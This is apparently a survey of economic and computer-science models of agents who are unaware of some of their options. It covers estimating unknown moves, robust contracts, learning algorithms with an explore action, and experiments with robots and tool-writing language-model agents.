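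In the down/across game, suppose A knows about B's "across", which gives A 0, but has never thought of B's "down". A thinks there is a probability q that B will make some unknown move, and expects to get v on average if B does. Going across is then worth

q × v + (1 − q) × 0 = qv.

Stopping gives A 1, so A goes across if qv is greater than 1. If q is 0.4, for example, v has to be above 2.5. In fact B is sure to play "down", which gives A 2, so the correct estimates are q = 1 and v = 2. A would go across with these estimates.

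A also has to think about B's motives. B won't give up its 2 from "across" for an unknown move that gives it less. If A's tree gives B more than 2 for the virtual move, the B in that tree is certain to make the move whenever it is available, so q is just the probability that the move exists, which the modeller can represent with a chance move. A should also estimate v from only the moves that B would want to make. Such moves are bad for A in chess, but in the down/across game B's best move happens to help A, though A can't know this.

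The formalism does not include a method for A to arrive at q and v. A chess programmer can check a scoring rule against thousands of finished games, but a player who suspects an unknown move for the first time has no past cases to check q and v against.

### Can an agent believe that it has missed something?

A can't estimate q unless it can consider that its list may be incomplete. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, prove that players in a standard model of belief cannot believe that their own lists are incomplete. As in the forest of trees, each player has a smaller tree that omits the paths it has not thought of. The player believes a statement if it is true at every point in that tree that the player considers possible.

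If A has never thought of B's "down", A's tree has four points: the start, the point after A's "down", the point after A's "across", and the point after both players go across. Grant and Quiggin treat two statements as the same if they are true at the same points, so A can express 2⁴ = 16 different statements. A is aware of all 16, so "There is something I am unaware of" is false throughout A's tree, and A believes that it has missed nothing. The real tree has a fifth point, after B's "down", so it allows 32 statements, but A can't express the 16 that involve this point.

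Grant and Quiggin nevertheless think that people are right to suspect that they have missed things. They propose that players use induction as well as deduction. They define a statement as having inductive support for a player if she believes that it was true at some earlier point and does not believe that it was ever false. A player who discovers a new move during the game knows that she had overlooked something before, and she has never found out that nothing was missing. The statement "There is something I am unaware of" therefore has inductive support for her. Players can also reason from what other people have overlooked. In the share sale, the buyer knows that the owner has not thought of the innovation, which gives the buyer some reason to suspect that she has overlooked something too.

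Inductive support is weaker than belief. In this model, the player has inductive support for a statement that she formally believes to be false, so she needs a rule for when to act on it. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she avoid an action if induction supports the claim that it will have unforeseen consequences. Under such a rule, the buyer and the owner do not trade.

Grant and Quiggin recognise that anyone who applied this rule to everything would never do anything. They answer that people also learn which kinds of problem rarely surprise them. This is sensible, but A can infer from this kind of induction only that it has probably missed something. It cannot infer whether q is 0.1 or 0.9, or anything about v.

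Other logics allow a player to believe that it has missed something. Grant and Quiggin's proof depends on representing unawareness by points missing from a tree, and they note that it fails for Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets, which are lists of sentences. For example, a model might have only one possible world, in which B can play "down". A's awareness set leaves out "B can play down" but includes "there is a sentence I am not aware of". The second sentence is true in that world and A is aware of it, so A explicitly knows that it is missing something, without being aware of what.

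This A is certain, but a sensible A might only suspect that it has missed something. If the language and A's awareness set are the same in every world that A considers possible, then "there is a sentence I am not aware of" is true in all of these worlds or false in all of them, so A can't be in doubt about it. To represent doubt, the modeller can use a richer language in some worlds than in others, so that A's awareness set is complete in some and incomplete in the rest. The total probability of the worlds where it is incomplete measures how strongly A suspects that it has missed something. Virtual moves avoid Grant and Quiggin's result differently, by adding a branch to A's tree that need not exist in the real tree.

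### "None of the above"

One can infer an agent's q and v from its choices. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, do this for a single decision maker who knows her actions and some of their consequences. They add a consequence, x, which means "none of the above". A state specifies what each action would lead to.

Their example is a choice between two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or lead to x. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, four of which do not include x. The old medicine has been used for some time without side effects, so the patient assigns zero probability to it leading to x. The new one did better in tests but may have long-term effects that nobody has foreseen. The probabilities here are invented.

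| | Success | Failure | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New medicine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose that success has a utility of 10 and failure a utility of 0. The old medicine then has an expected utility of 6, and the new one has 7 + 0.1 × u(x), where u(x) is the utility of x. The patient takes the new medicine if u(x) is above −10. Two people with the same probabilities can therefore choose differently: someone who gives x a utility of −20 stays with the old medicine, while someone who gives it −5 switches. A model without x can't explain this difference. If it divided the 0.1 probability of x between success and failure in proportion to their own probabilities, the new medicine would have an expected utility of about 7.8, and both people should take it.

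Karni and Vierø show how the patient's choices could reveal her utility for x, a consequence that nobody can yet describe. Nobody can offer her a bet that gives her x whatever happens, because if nothing unforeseen turns up, there is no x to give her. Karni and Vierø therefore allow options to deliver x only in states where x occurs, such as a promise of "whatever new consequence we discover, if we discover one". They prove that if her preferences among such options are consistent in certain ways, those preferences determine a unique probability for each state and a utility for x on the same scale as her other utilities. One condition is that how she compares x with known consequences must not depend on what she would get if nothing unforeseen happened.

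On this approach, q and v are the patient's own. Her utility for x reflects whether the unknown frightens or excites her, and the theory does not judge whether her fear is reasonable. It also gives every unforeseen consequence the same utility, so a mild rash counts the same as liver failure. Nor does a discovery always make x less likely. As Karni and Vierø point out, explorers who mapped new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions. (They link the probabilities before and after a discovery by a rule called reverse Bayesianism.)

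Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to later work. For A, a move by B that A has not thought of is an unforeseen consequence of going across, so this omission matters less for A than it might seem.

### Counting past surprises

Someone with enough experience can base q on how often she has been surprised. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers a decision maker who encounters objects one by one without knowing beforehand what they will be. The objects might be the results of research projects that an agency funds. The agency can assign a probability to the next result being new, even though it can't assign one to a discovery it has no concept of.

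The agent labels objects only by the order in which they first appeared. After three results, it can distinguish "the first result came up twice, then a new one came up" from "the first result came up once, then a new one came up twice". If it thinks that every draw works in the same way, it should consider these two sequences equally likely, because in each one object appears twice and another appears once.

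Schipper shows that with a few more conditions of this sort, the agency's beliefs must follow a simple rule. After T draws that have produced k different objects, the probability that the next object will be new is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ),

and the probability that it will be a particular object that has already come up n times is (n − α) / (T + θ). The number θ reflects how much novelty the agency expects at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how far past novelties lead it to expect more. Its choices among bets reveal both numbers.

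The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed the oldest version of the rule in 1838, with α = 0 and θ = 1. It works like an urn that starts with one black ball, which stands for novelty. After each draw you put the ball back and add another, which is a new colour if you drew the black ball and the same colour as the drawn ball otherwise. After T draws the urn holds T + 1 balls, so the chance of drawing the black one is 1/(T + 1).

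Suppose that A has gone across against nine opponents. The table shows the probability that the tenth will reply with a move that A has not seen before.

| Earlier replies | α = 0, θ = 1 | α = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine opponents went across | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The nine opponents used four different moves | 0.10 | 0.30 |

De Morgan's rule uses only the number of rounds, while the rule in the last column also gives weight to earlier surprises. In the first row, A knows only one reply, which gives it 0, so it goes across only if v is above 10 under De Morgan's rule, or above about 6.7 under the other. In the second row, A would also count the payoffs from the moves it has already discovered, and it could use their average to estimate v.

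This works only if opponents keep behaving the same way, which a rival may not do if they are saving an unusual move until A has a lot to lose. A also has to go across to collect any data.

### One value for every surprise

Some actions are more likely than others to lead to surprises. In Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), *Unintended Consequences*, an agent acts repeatedly and has one or more causal models of how its actions affect the world. A surprise is a result that none of these models can explain. For each action a, the agent has a probability ξ(a) that the action will lead to a surprise. It also has a single number v*, the value it puts on learning something unforeseeable, including the effect on later choices. It rates each action by

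V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a if there is no surprise),

where the last term covers both the immediate payoff and the discounted value of later choices.

Halpern and colleagues tell the story of a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. In their version, the governor does not consider that he might be surprised. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5.

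Suppose instead that he values a surprise at −5 and is sure that doing nothing will not lead to one. If he considers only the immediate payoff, the bounty is worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ) = −1 − 4ξ, where ξ is the probability that the bounty will lead to a surprise. He gives up the plan if ξ is above ¼, without needing to think of cobra farms.

A chance of surprise makes an action more attractive if its value without a surprise is below v*, and less attractive if that value is above v*. The agent therefore experiments mainly when its familiar options are poor. Another of their examples is a tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe gets 9 from praying and expects 0 if it doesn't pray. If we count only a single day and assume that prayer never leads to a surprise, the tribe would skip its prayers only if ξ × v* were above 9. This is the same kind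 of condition as A's qv > 1. If it doesn't hold, the tribe keeps praying and never learns that the sun would rise anyway.

Halpern and colleagues let the agent revise its surprise probabilities after each result but do not say how. Schipper's rule is one candidate, if the agent keeps a separate count for each action. Choosing v* is harder, because this single value has to cover both finding a cure and causing an explosion. Virtual moves are more flexible, because each can have its own payoffs, but the agent then has to guess more numbers.

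### Preparing for the worst

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows what someone can do without any estimate of q or v. A *principal*, such as a factory owner, hires an agent. She knows some of the actions he could take, but there may be others, and she has no probabilities for them. She sees how much he produces but not how, so she can base his pay only on his output, and she can't pay him less than zero. She judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her, whatever other actions he turns out to have.

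Carroll proves that, by this standard, no contract is better than the best *linear* contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. In Carroll's example, the agent gets a third, and the principal knows of one action that would give the agent 400 on average after his costs. He will choose a different action only if it gives him at least as much, so his pay averages at least 400 whatever he does. The principal keeps twice what she pays him, so she is sure of at least 800 on average.

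For a general share α, let U₀ be the most that the agent can get from the actions the principal knows about. Whatever he does,

his average pay ≥ his average pay − his costs ≥ U₀.

She keeps (1 − α)/α times what she pays him, so her average profit is at least U₀ × (1 − α)/α.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she knows of only one action, which always produces 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. Then U₀ is 100α − 25.

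| Agent's share | U₀ | Her profit if he takes the known action | Her guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |

If his share is small, the agent gains so little from the known action that he might prefer an easier one that produces much less. A large share rewards him well for working but leaves little for her. A 50 per cent share gives her the best guarantee.

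*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that no other kind of contract does better. For any contract, let w(y) be the payment for output y. Let U₀(w) be the most the agent can get under this contract from the known actions, and let V(w) be the principal's guaranteed profit.

1. Only the action that the agent takes affects her profit, so the worst case needs just one unknown action. He will take it only if it gives him at least U₀(w). V(w) is therefore her lowest average profit over all mixtures of outputs that give him an average pay of at least U₀(w).
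2. This is a linear programming problem. The duality theorem for such problems says that there are two numbers, μ and λ ≥ 0, for which y − w(y) ≥ μ + λw(y) at every output y, and V(w) = μ + λU₀(w).
3. Now define a new contract that turns the inequality into an equation: w′(y) = (y − μ)/(1 + λ). Rearranging the inequality shows that w′ pays at least as much as w at every output, so U₀(w′) ≥ U₀(w).
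4. Under w′, her average profit is exactly μ + λ × (his average pay). This is at least μ + λU₀(w′), which is at least μ + λU₀(w), or V(w). The new contract is therefore at least as good for her as the old one.
5. The lowest possible output is 0, and at that output the inequality in step 2 implies that μ is not positive. So w′ consists of a fixed payment of −μ/(1 + λ), which may be zero, and a share 1/(1 + λ) of output. Dropping the fixed payment does not change what the agent does and saves her money. The contract that remains is linear and guarantees her at least V(w).

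Suppose that output can be anything from 0 to 100 and she offers a bonus of 60 for an output of 80 or more. The known action gives the agent 35 and leaves her with 40. But he might also have an action that costs him nothing and produces 80 with probability 7/12 and nothing otherwise. This also gives him 35 on average, and the proof assumes that he breaks ties against her, so she gets only 20 × 7/12, or 11.7, on average. Here μ is 0 and λ is ⅓, so the proof replaces the bonus with a 75 per cent share, which guarantees her 16.7. Lowering the share to 50 per cent raises the guarantee to 25.

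Carroll's result covers only contracts that the principal chooses without randomising. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that whenever a best linear contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can guarantee herself more by drawing a linear contract at random. Kambhampati and colleagues add that the gain can be arbitrarily large, and that she needs only linear contracts in the draw. Randomising is no better than a fixed contract, however, if the worst-case set of unknown actions can depend on which contract she draws.

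### Making it safe to go across

Worst-case reasoning is little help to A in the original down/across game. It always leads A to stop, because A gets 0 if B goes across and an unknown move could be even worse. But suppose the payoffs are money, and the players agree beforehand that if A goes across, they will pool their winnings and B will take 40 per cent. B can then be sure of 0.8 by going across, which produces a total of 2. B will make an unknown move only if it gives B at least 0.8, which requires a total of at least 2. A therefore gets at least 1.2 from going across, compared with 1 from stopping. In fact B plays "down", which produces a total of 5, so A gets 3 and B gets 2.

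A can now go across without any idea what B will do. The guarantee holds only if the pool contains everything A cares about. If B's unknown move might also ruin A's reputation, B could take its 40 per cent and leave A to bear that loss alone.

Carroll's model has the same weakness. It also needs a limit on how bad outcomes can get, because it measures output from the lowest possible level. Suppose the factory owner realises that an unknown action might also do up to 100 worth of damage to her machines. The known action now produces 200 above the new minimum. The best share to offer the agent is now about 35 per cent, which guarantees her 83.6 above that minimum, a loss of about 16. By the worst-case standard, she should not hire him at all. The model also assumes that she is right that the known action is available to him, and that both of them care only about average amounts of money.

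### What each method needs

| Method | What someone has to supply | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual moves | Payoffs for each player and the chance that the move exists | Nothing in the player's experience resembles the missing move |
| Induction from surprises | Past discoveries, or other people's oversights | The player needs to know how likely or how bad a surprise is |
| "None of the above" | Choices among options, some of which deliver x | The person's fears or hopes are misplaced |
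| Counting new objects | A record of past draws, α and θ | The source of the surprises changes |
| A single surprise value | A probability of surprise for each action, and v* | Some surprises are far worse than others |
| A linear contract | A known action, an output both sides can measure, and its lowest possible value | The agent can do harm that the output does not reflect |

An agent can combine some of these methods. If it often makes the same kind of choice and surprises do it little damage, it can count the surprises to estimate q and average their payoffs to estimate v. That average is much less useful to an agent that a single bad surprise could ruin. If such an agent is still in business, it has never had a ruinous surprise, so its records make the unknown look safer than it is. It has more to gain from an arrangement like the shared pool, in which the other player can't profit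 from a surprise at its expense.

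## Can an agent learn to act well when it must first find its actions?

An agent that suspects it has missed an action can also look for it. The employee who has never heard of the training scheme might spend an evening asking what else her firm offers, and a robot might try movements at random. Searching takes time and may turn up nothing, so it is not obvious that an agent can learn to act well this way.

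### Adding an "explore" action

The usual model of repeated choice is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. P(s, s′, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and R(s, s′, a) is the reward for that step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action, and a good policy has a high average reward. By 2002, computer scientists had algorithms that could learn P and R by trial and error and come close to the best policy in a reasonable time. These algorithms assumed that the agent knew all its actions.

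Halpern and colleagues dropped the assumption that an agent knows all its actions from the start in 2010, in the same paper that distinguishes potential actions from useful ones. Their agent starts with some of the useful actions and an extra one called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the chance that the tth attempt to explore in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain to be found there and the earlier attempts found nothing. The agent is aware that there may be actions it doesn't know about, since otherwise it would have no reason to explore.

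Halpern and colleagues assume that D does not fall as j rises, so having more actions to find never makes it harder to find one. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the switch on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so her chance rises. If each attempt is a movement picked at random from a large set, the chance stays the same. A mathematician looking for a proof tries her most promising ideas first, so her chance falls. Halpern and colleagues also expect it to fall, but because she increasingly doubts that a proof exists. That reason doesn't fit D, which is the chance of discovery given that there is something to find.

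Unforeseen states cause less trouble than unforeseen actions, because an agent can reach a new state by accident, using the actions it already has. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent with a fixed set of actions that encounters states it had never considered. The agent gives each new state the average value of the states it knows, then corrects this value from experience. They prove that the agent's total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on a "homeland" assumption, that unknown states are very probably no better than the average known one.

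### A search that may never succeed

Suppose that the employee chooses every evening between overtime, which is worth 1, and exploring, which is worth 0 that evening. Training would be worth 3 an evening if she found it. She even knows that exactly one action is missing and that it is worth 3, just as a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth without having it. Let D(1, t) be 1/(t + 1)², so that her chance of finding the scheme is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance that her first t attempts all fail is

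(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The product is this simple because each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)/k × (k + 1)/k, so nearly all the terms cancel. The chance of failure is 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.55 after ten and about 0.505 after a hundred, and it always stays above ½. Whatever she does, her expected average is at most 2 an evening, halfway between 1 and 3.

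This example comes from Halpern and colleagues, with the employee's payoffs in place of their r₁ and r₂. They also prove more generally that if D(1, t) is always below 1 and the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite, there is some fixed shortfall that no algorithm can be sure of avoiding. This is because, when the sum is finite, a product of terms 1 − D(1, t) stays above some positive number, so there is always a real chance of never finding the action. The result requires at least two states and an unknown action that could improve on the known ones. In a problem with a single state and j missing actions, the sum of D(j, t) must be finite instead.

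If the sum of D(1, t) is infinite, the chance of failing forever is zero. The agent can then learn to play near-optimally, meaning it can get arbitrarily close to the best average reward with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### How long to keep looking

Halpern and colleagues prove this second result with an algorithm called URMAX, which extends an earlier one called RMAX. An RMAX agent plans as if every action it has not yet tried often enough would lead to the highest possible reward for ever. It therefore either does well or ends up trying something it knows little about. Once it has tried an action often enough in a state, it replaces the optimistic guess with the results it has seen.

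URMAX treats exploring in a similar way, but with a limit on the number of attempts. When the agent reaches the limit in a state, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, and so never explores there again. The limit is the smallest number K for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, K) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is the number of states and δ is the risk of failure that the agent accepts. The rule comes from the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). The chance that K attempts all miss an action is therefore at most e to the power of minus the sum, which is at most δ/4N. Across all N states this adds up to no more than δ/4. The rest of δ allows for mistakes about what the actions do.

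With one state and δ = 0.05, the sum has to reach ln 80, or about 4.38.

| D(1, t) | Attempts needed if δ = 0.05 | Attempts needed if δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 67 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 121 | 1,220 |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | no number is enough | no number is enough |

How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. When D is constant, the sum grows in proportion to the number of attempts, and cutting the risk to a tenth takes only 23 more of them. When D is 1/(t + 1), the sum grows like a logarithm, and the same cut multiplies the total number of attempts by about ten. In the third row, the sum grows like the logarithm of a logarithm. It still grows without bound, so the agent can learn in principle, but learning would take far more time than any agent has. Halpern and colleagues prove that learning in polynomial time is possible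 if the sum grows at least as fast as some multiple of ln t. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches URMAX's running time, so no other algorithm can do much better.

The rule requires slightly more attempts than necessary. When D is 1/(t + 1), the chance that K attempts all fail is exactly 1/(K + 1), so 79 attempts would be enough to reduce it to the required 1 in 80.

An agent using URMAX must know D, but not the number of states, the number of actions, or the highest reward. It starts with low guesses for those three numbers, raises each by one every round, and follows each round's policy long enough to keep its average reward up. The guesses eventually become high enough, but the agent cannot tell when, so the algorithm never stops.

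### A robot that looks for ways to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2016) applied the theory to a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away, without falling over. In one run, each of six leg and ankle joints had three possible positions, and an action was a sequence of four poses. That makes (3⁶)⁴ potential actions, or about 282 billion. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall.

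| Search method | Potential actions | Useful actions found in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 |
| Random tests, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 |
| Hints from a human expert | 6.6 trillion | 180 |

The hints included a rough order for the leg movements and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. They led to gaits with a higher average reward than random testing did, although bad hints made the robot do worse. The best gait moved the robot backwards at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for this type of robot. A simpler method, which found useful actions and repeated them, produced one stable gait at 0.0058 metres per second. Rong and colleagues ran each search only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

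In the model, a teacher keeps the discovery probability D(1, t) at or above some β > 0, however many attempts have failed. Learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of potential ones. Random testing also has a positive lower bound, but a very small one. If one useful action remains undiscovered among 282 billion potential actions, D(1, t) is 1 in 282 billion. The sum of D(1, t) over all t is still infinite, so URMAX is sure to work, but the rule calls for about 1.2 trillion attempts in a single state.

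### Learning actions from an expert

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, designed an agent that learns about new actions from an expert. It can also learn about *variables*, or features of the world, that it had never considered. In their example, an agent prescribes a drug, and a pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered gene, unknown to the agent, that makes the drug harmful.

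The expert lets the agent learn by itself most of the time. It gives advice only if some time has passed since it last did so, the agent's average loss is above a tolerance β, and a better action exists. It then tells the agent which action would have been better in the last step. If that action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its set of actions. The expert chooses advice that introduces as few new actions as possible.

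The agent discovers variables when its information is inconsistent. Suppose the expert recommends the drug for one patient and advises against it for another who looks the same to the agent. The patients must differ in a way the agent can't see, so it asks how they differ, and the expert mentions the gene. The agent asks a similar question when two outcomes that look identical give different rewards. If it can't work out why a variable matters, it asks what the variable affects.

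The agent's old records do not show which patients had the gene, so the agent discards them but keeps the probabilities it learned from them as a starting point. A new action is easier to handle, because the agent knows it never took that action before and can keep its records.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to β or less, however little it was aware of at the start. In 2019 they tested the agent on randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. It began aware of only one action variable and one outcome variable, and made 5,000 choices, a tenth of them at random. They averaged the results over 100 repeats. At all three sizes the agent learned to act optimally, and did so sooner than a version that forgot everything at each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the expert never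 mentioned the last few actions.

A companion paper, *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), covers sequences of choices. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and at first knows only how to move. The expert tells it about buying and delivering coffee. If the expert is very tolerant, the robot never hears that it can pick up an umbrella, which would keep it dry but add little to its reward. The method also worked in a simulated factory with 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, where the expert's tolerance mattered more.

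Rong and colleagues assume that the chance of discovering a new action always stays above some positive constant. With this expert, the agent is likely to hear of a new action while it is doing badly, but the chance drops to zero once its losses are within the expert's tolerance. The discovery probabilities then have a finite sum, so the agent can remain up to β short of the best policy. That shortfall may be acceptable if it avoids taking up too much of the expert's time. A bigger limitation is that the expert must be infallible and already know every action that matters, so the agent can't learn of an action that nobody has thought of.

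### Agents that write their own tools

Since about 2023, AI agents based on language models have been adding to their own actions by writing *tools*, which are small programs that they can use again later. The agent could have written any of these programs from the start, so a tool is a new combination of old moves. Researchers nevertheless model tools as separate actions. In *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026), the agent's action space consists of reasoning steps, uses of built-in tools, uses of tools it has created, and requests to create a tool. Such a request is much like the explore action, except that the agent makes it with a particular need in mind. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes the growth of a toolbox T as

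Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ ∪ {pₜ},

where pₜ is the code that the agent has just run. This toolbox grows during a single task, and the agent does not carry it over to the next one.

In *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how fast such a set grows. Their agent started with no tools and answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It wrote a tool whenever it found it lacked one and merged tools that did similar things, and it created only 97 tools. The researchers then gave it four other tests, with and without these tools.

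| Test | New tools, starting with none | New tools, starting with the first set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 18 | 8 |
| xbench-ScienceQA | 13 | 0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 16 | 0 |

The agent's accuracy was slightly higher on all four tests when it started with the first set. But discovery did not slow down steadily. Late in the first test, when the questions moved from mathematics to social science and other subjects, the agent suddenly wrote many more tools. Its record on mathematics would have been a poor guide to how much it still had to find. The agent also writes a tool only when it notices that it needs one, so a count of zero could mean that it has everything it needs or that it is unaware of what it lacks.

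Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested 222 tools written by agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each tool new inputs of the kind it was meant to handle, and 215 scored zero. Hand-written tools passed all the same tests, so the tests were not impossible. Agents that wrote tools completed between 29 and 36 per cent of their tasks, compared with 34 per cent for an agent that kept to its original tools. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, nearly all the new actions were potential actions and very few were useful. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 8 percentage points in task completion. It also used a single model, from October 2025, and later models may write better tools.

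Having more actions can also make an agent's choices worse. An ideal agent can ignore an option it does not want, but *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) warns that showing a language model its full library of tools can impair its decisions. It proposes keeping a separate set for each recurring type of task, with tools chosen by how helpful their outputs have been.

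In other work, the agent receives the actions instead of having to find them. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) lets a language model output actions for a particular environment as well as words, and the model learns by trial and error when to use them. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) gives an agent a complete, possibly extremely long, list of tools and treats discovery as finding the few that matter.

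### Can anyone know the discovery probability?

Halpern and colleagues treat D as the agent's subjective probability and give it to URMAX as an input. If D is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the employee thinks that each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success. She gives up after 44 attempts, believing there was only a 1 per cent chance of missing the training scheme. If D is really 1/(t + 1)², the chance was 51 per cent.

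Her mistake also affects what she should conclude from failing. Suppose she initially put the probability that there was something to find at 50 per cent. After 44 failures, Bayes' rule reduces that probability to about 1 per cent if D is 0.1, but only to 34 per cent if D is 1/(t + 1)². In the second case it never falls below a third, however long she searches.

No record of past attempts can show whether the sum of the discovery probabilities is finite. Two searches might both have a discovery probability of 1/(t + 1)² for the first million attempts, after which one continues to follow that formula and the other stays at a tiny positive constant. Near-optimal play is possible in the second search but not in the first, and the agent can't tell from the first million attempts which one it is in. The agent could use De Morgan's rule for counting new objects, which gives the tth draw a 1/t chance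 of being new. The sum of these chances is infinite, but the agent assumes this by adopting the rule rather than learning it from data.

An agent can do better if it understands how its search works. If it tests a known, finite set of movements at random, it knows that D is constant and that D(1, t) is at least one divided by the number of potential actions. For the walking robot, however, this bound leads to the 1.2 trillion attempts. A more realistic figure depends on how many useful actions there are. If the 89 useful actions the robot found had been the only ones, a random test would have succeeded about once in 3 billion tries, and one day on a laptop would not have been enough to find them. There must therefore have been many more, but nobody knew how many.

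Knowing the number of missing actions matters even more if a larger number makes each search harder. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which D(j, t) is 1/(t + j), so the chance of t failures in a row with j actions missing is j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 5 missing actions can stop after 95 failures, with at most a 5 per cent risk of having missed something. An agent that knows no limit can never draw this conclusion, because t failures in a row would still have a probability of 90 per cent if 9t actions were missing.

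These results are about what happens in the very long run. Halpern and colleagues leave open what an agent should do when it cannot hope to learn near-optimal play. For an agent with limited time, the decision can be simpler. Suppose that the employee is sure the missing action exists. Exploring tonight costs her the 1 she would have earned from overtime, and a discovery would gain her 2 on each of the n evenings she has left after that. If her chances do not improve with each failure, she should make the tth attempt only if

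2n × D(1, t) > 1.

If D is constant at 0.1, she should explore as long as more than 5 evenings remain. If D is 1/(t + 1)², a tenth attempt is worthwhile only if she has more than 60 evenings left, and a 44th only if she has more than 1,012. If she isn't sure there is anything to find, she can multiply D by the probability that there is. Either way, she needs only a rough estimate of her chance of success tonight, and it doesn't matter whether an infinite sum converges.

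## What happens to a game when players discover new actions?

An agent can also discover an action without looking for it, by seeing someone else use it. The unaware A in the down/across game never gets this chance, because it always ends the game at the first move. In other games, a single round of play is enough for a player to discover an action it was unaware of.

### A game that lasts one round

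Schipper gives the example of a principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has three possible actions, but the principal knows of only two. If he takes the third, she gets 0 and he gets 10. The story and the other payoffs in this version are invented.

| What happens | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| She does the work herself | 5 | 0 |
| She delegates and he works quickly | 6 | 5 |
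| She delegates and he works thoroughly | 8 | 4 |
| She delegates and he sells her client list | 0 | 10 |

The principal has never thought of the agent's third action, selling the list, which is in the last row. Delegating looks better to her than doing the work herself, whichever way the agent works, so she delegates, and he sells the list. The next time there is a job to do, she knows about the third action and does the work herself.

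Every solution that game theorists had proposed for games with unawareness, including Halpern and Rêgo's generalized Nash equilibrium, predicts that in the first round she delegates and he sells the list. Schipper accepts the prediction but denies that this is an equilibrium in the sense of a point where learning stops, because the principal will not see the game the same way again. In *Self-Confirming Games*, Schipper (2017) called such games "self-destroying", since rational play destroys the view of the game that made it rational. This objection matters only if the players will meet again, so it does not weaken the prediction for a single deal between strangers.

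### From one game to the next

Schipper's alternative is a *discovery process*, in which each state is a whole game. The state includes what every player has in mind at each point, and what it thinks the others have in mind. If Γₜ is the game in round t and sₜ the strategies that the players use in it, the next game is

Γₜ₊₁ = D(Γₜ, sₜ),

where D updates the players' awareness. The physical moves and the payoffs stay the same. Whatever a player has noticed by the end of one round, it has in mind from the start of the next. The update adds awareness and nothing else, so a player who could not see a rival's sealed bid in the first round still can't see it in the second. To record discoveries that result from the last move, Schipper also specifies what each player notices at the end of the game, which includes at least its own payoff.

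In a *self-confirming game*, players discover nothing through any behaviour that the modeller's assumptions allow, so the process never leaves that game. The second game in the example is self-confirming, and so is the down/across game with an unaware A.

Every discovery process ends in such a game. Players do not forget moves, so each change adds something to at least one player's view, and the process never returns to an earlier state. The number of possible states is finite, so the changes must stop. For example, if one player has overlooked three moves and the other has overlooked two, their views can change in at most five rounds.

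The modeller must also say how players act along the way. They can't choose the best plan for the whole process, because a player who could draw up that plan would already know everything there was to discover. Schipper instead assumes that in each game they use strategies that survive extensive-form rationalizability, the elimination procedure of Heifetz and colleagues. He then proves that from any finite game with unawareness, a process of this kind leads to a self-confirming game, and that this game has a *self-confirming equilibrium* in surviving strategies. Such an equilibrium meets three conditions:

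- No player's awareness changes during play.
- Each player acts rationally, given its beliefs, at every point that play reaches.
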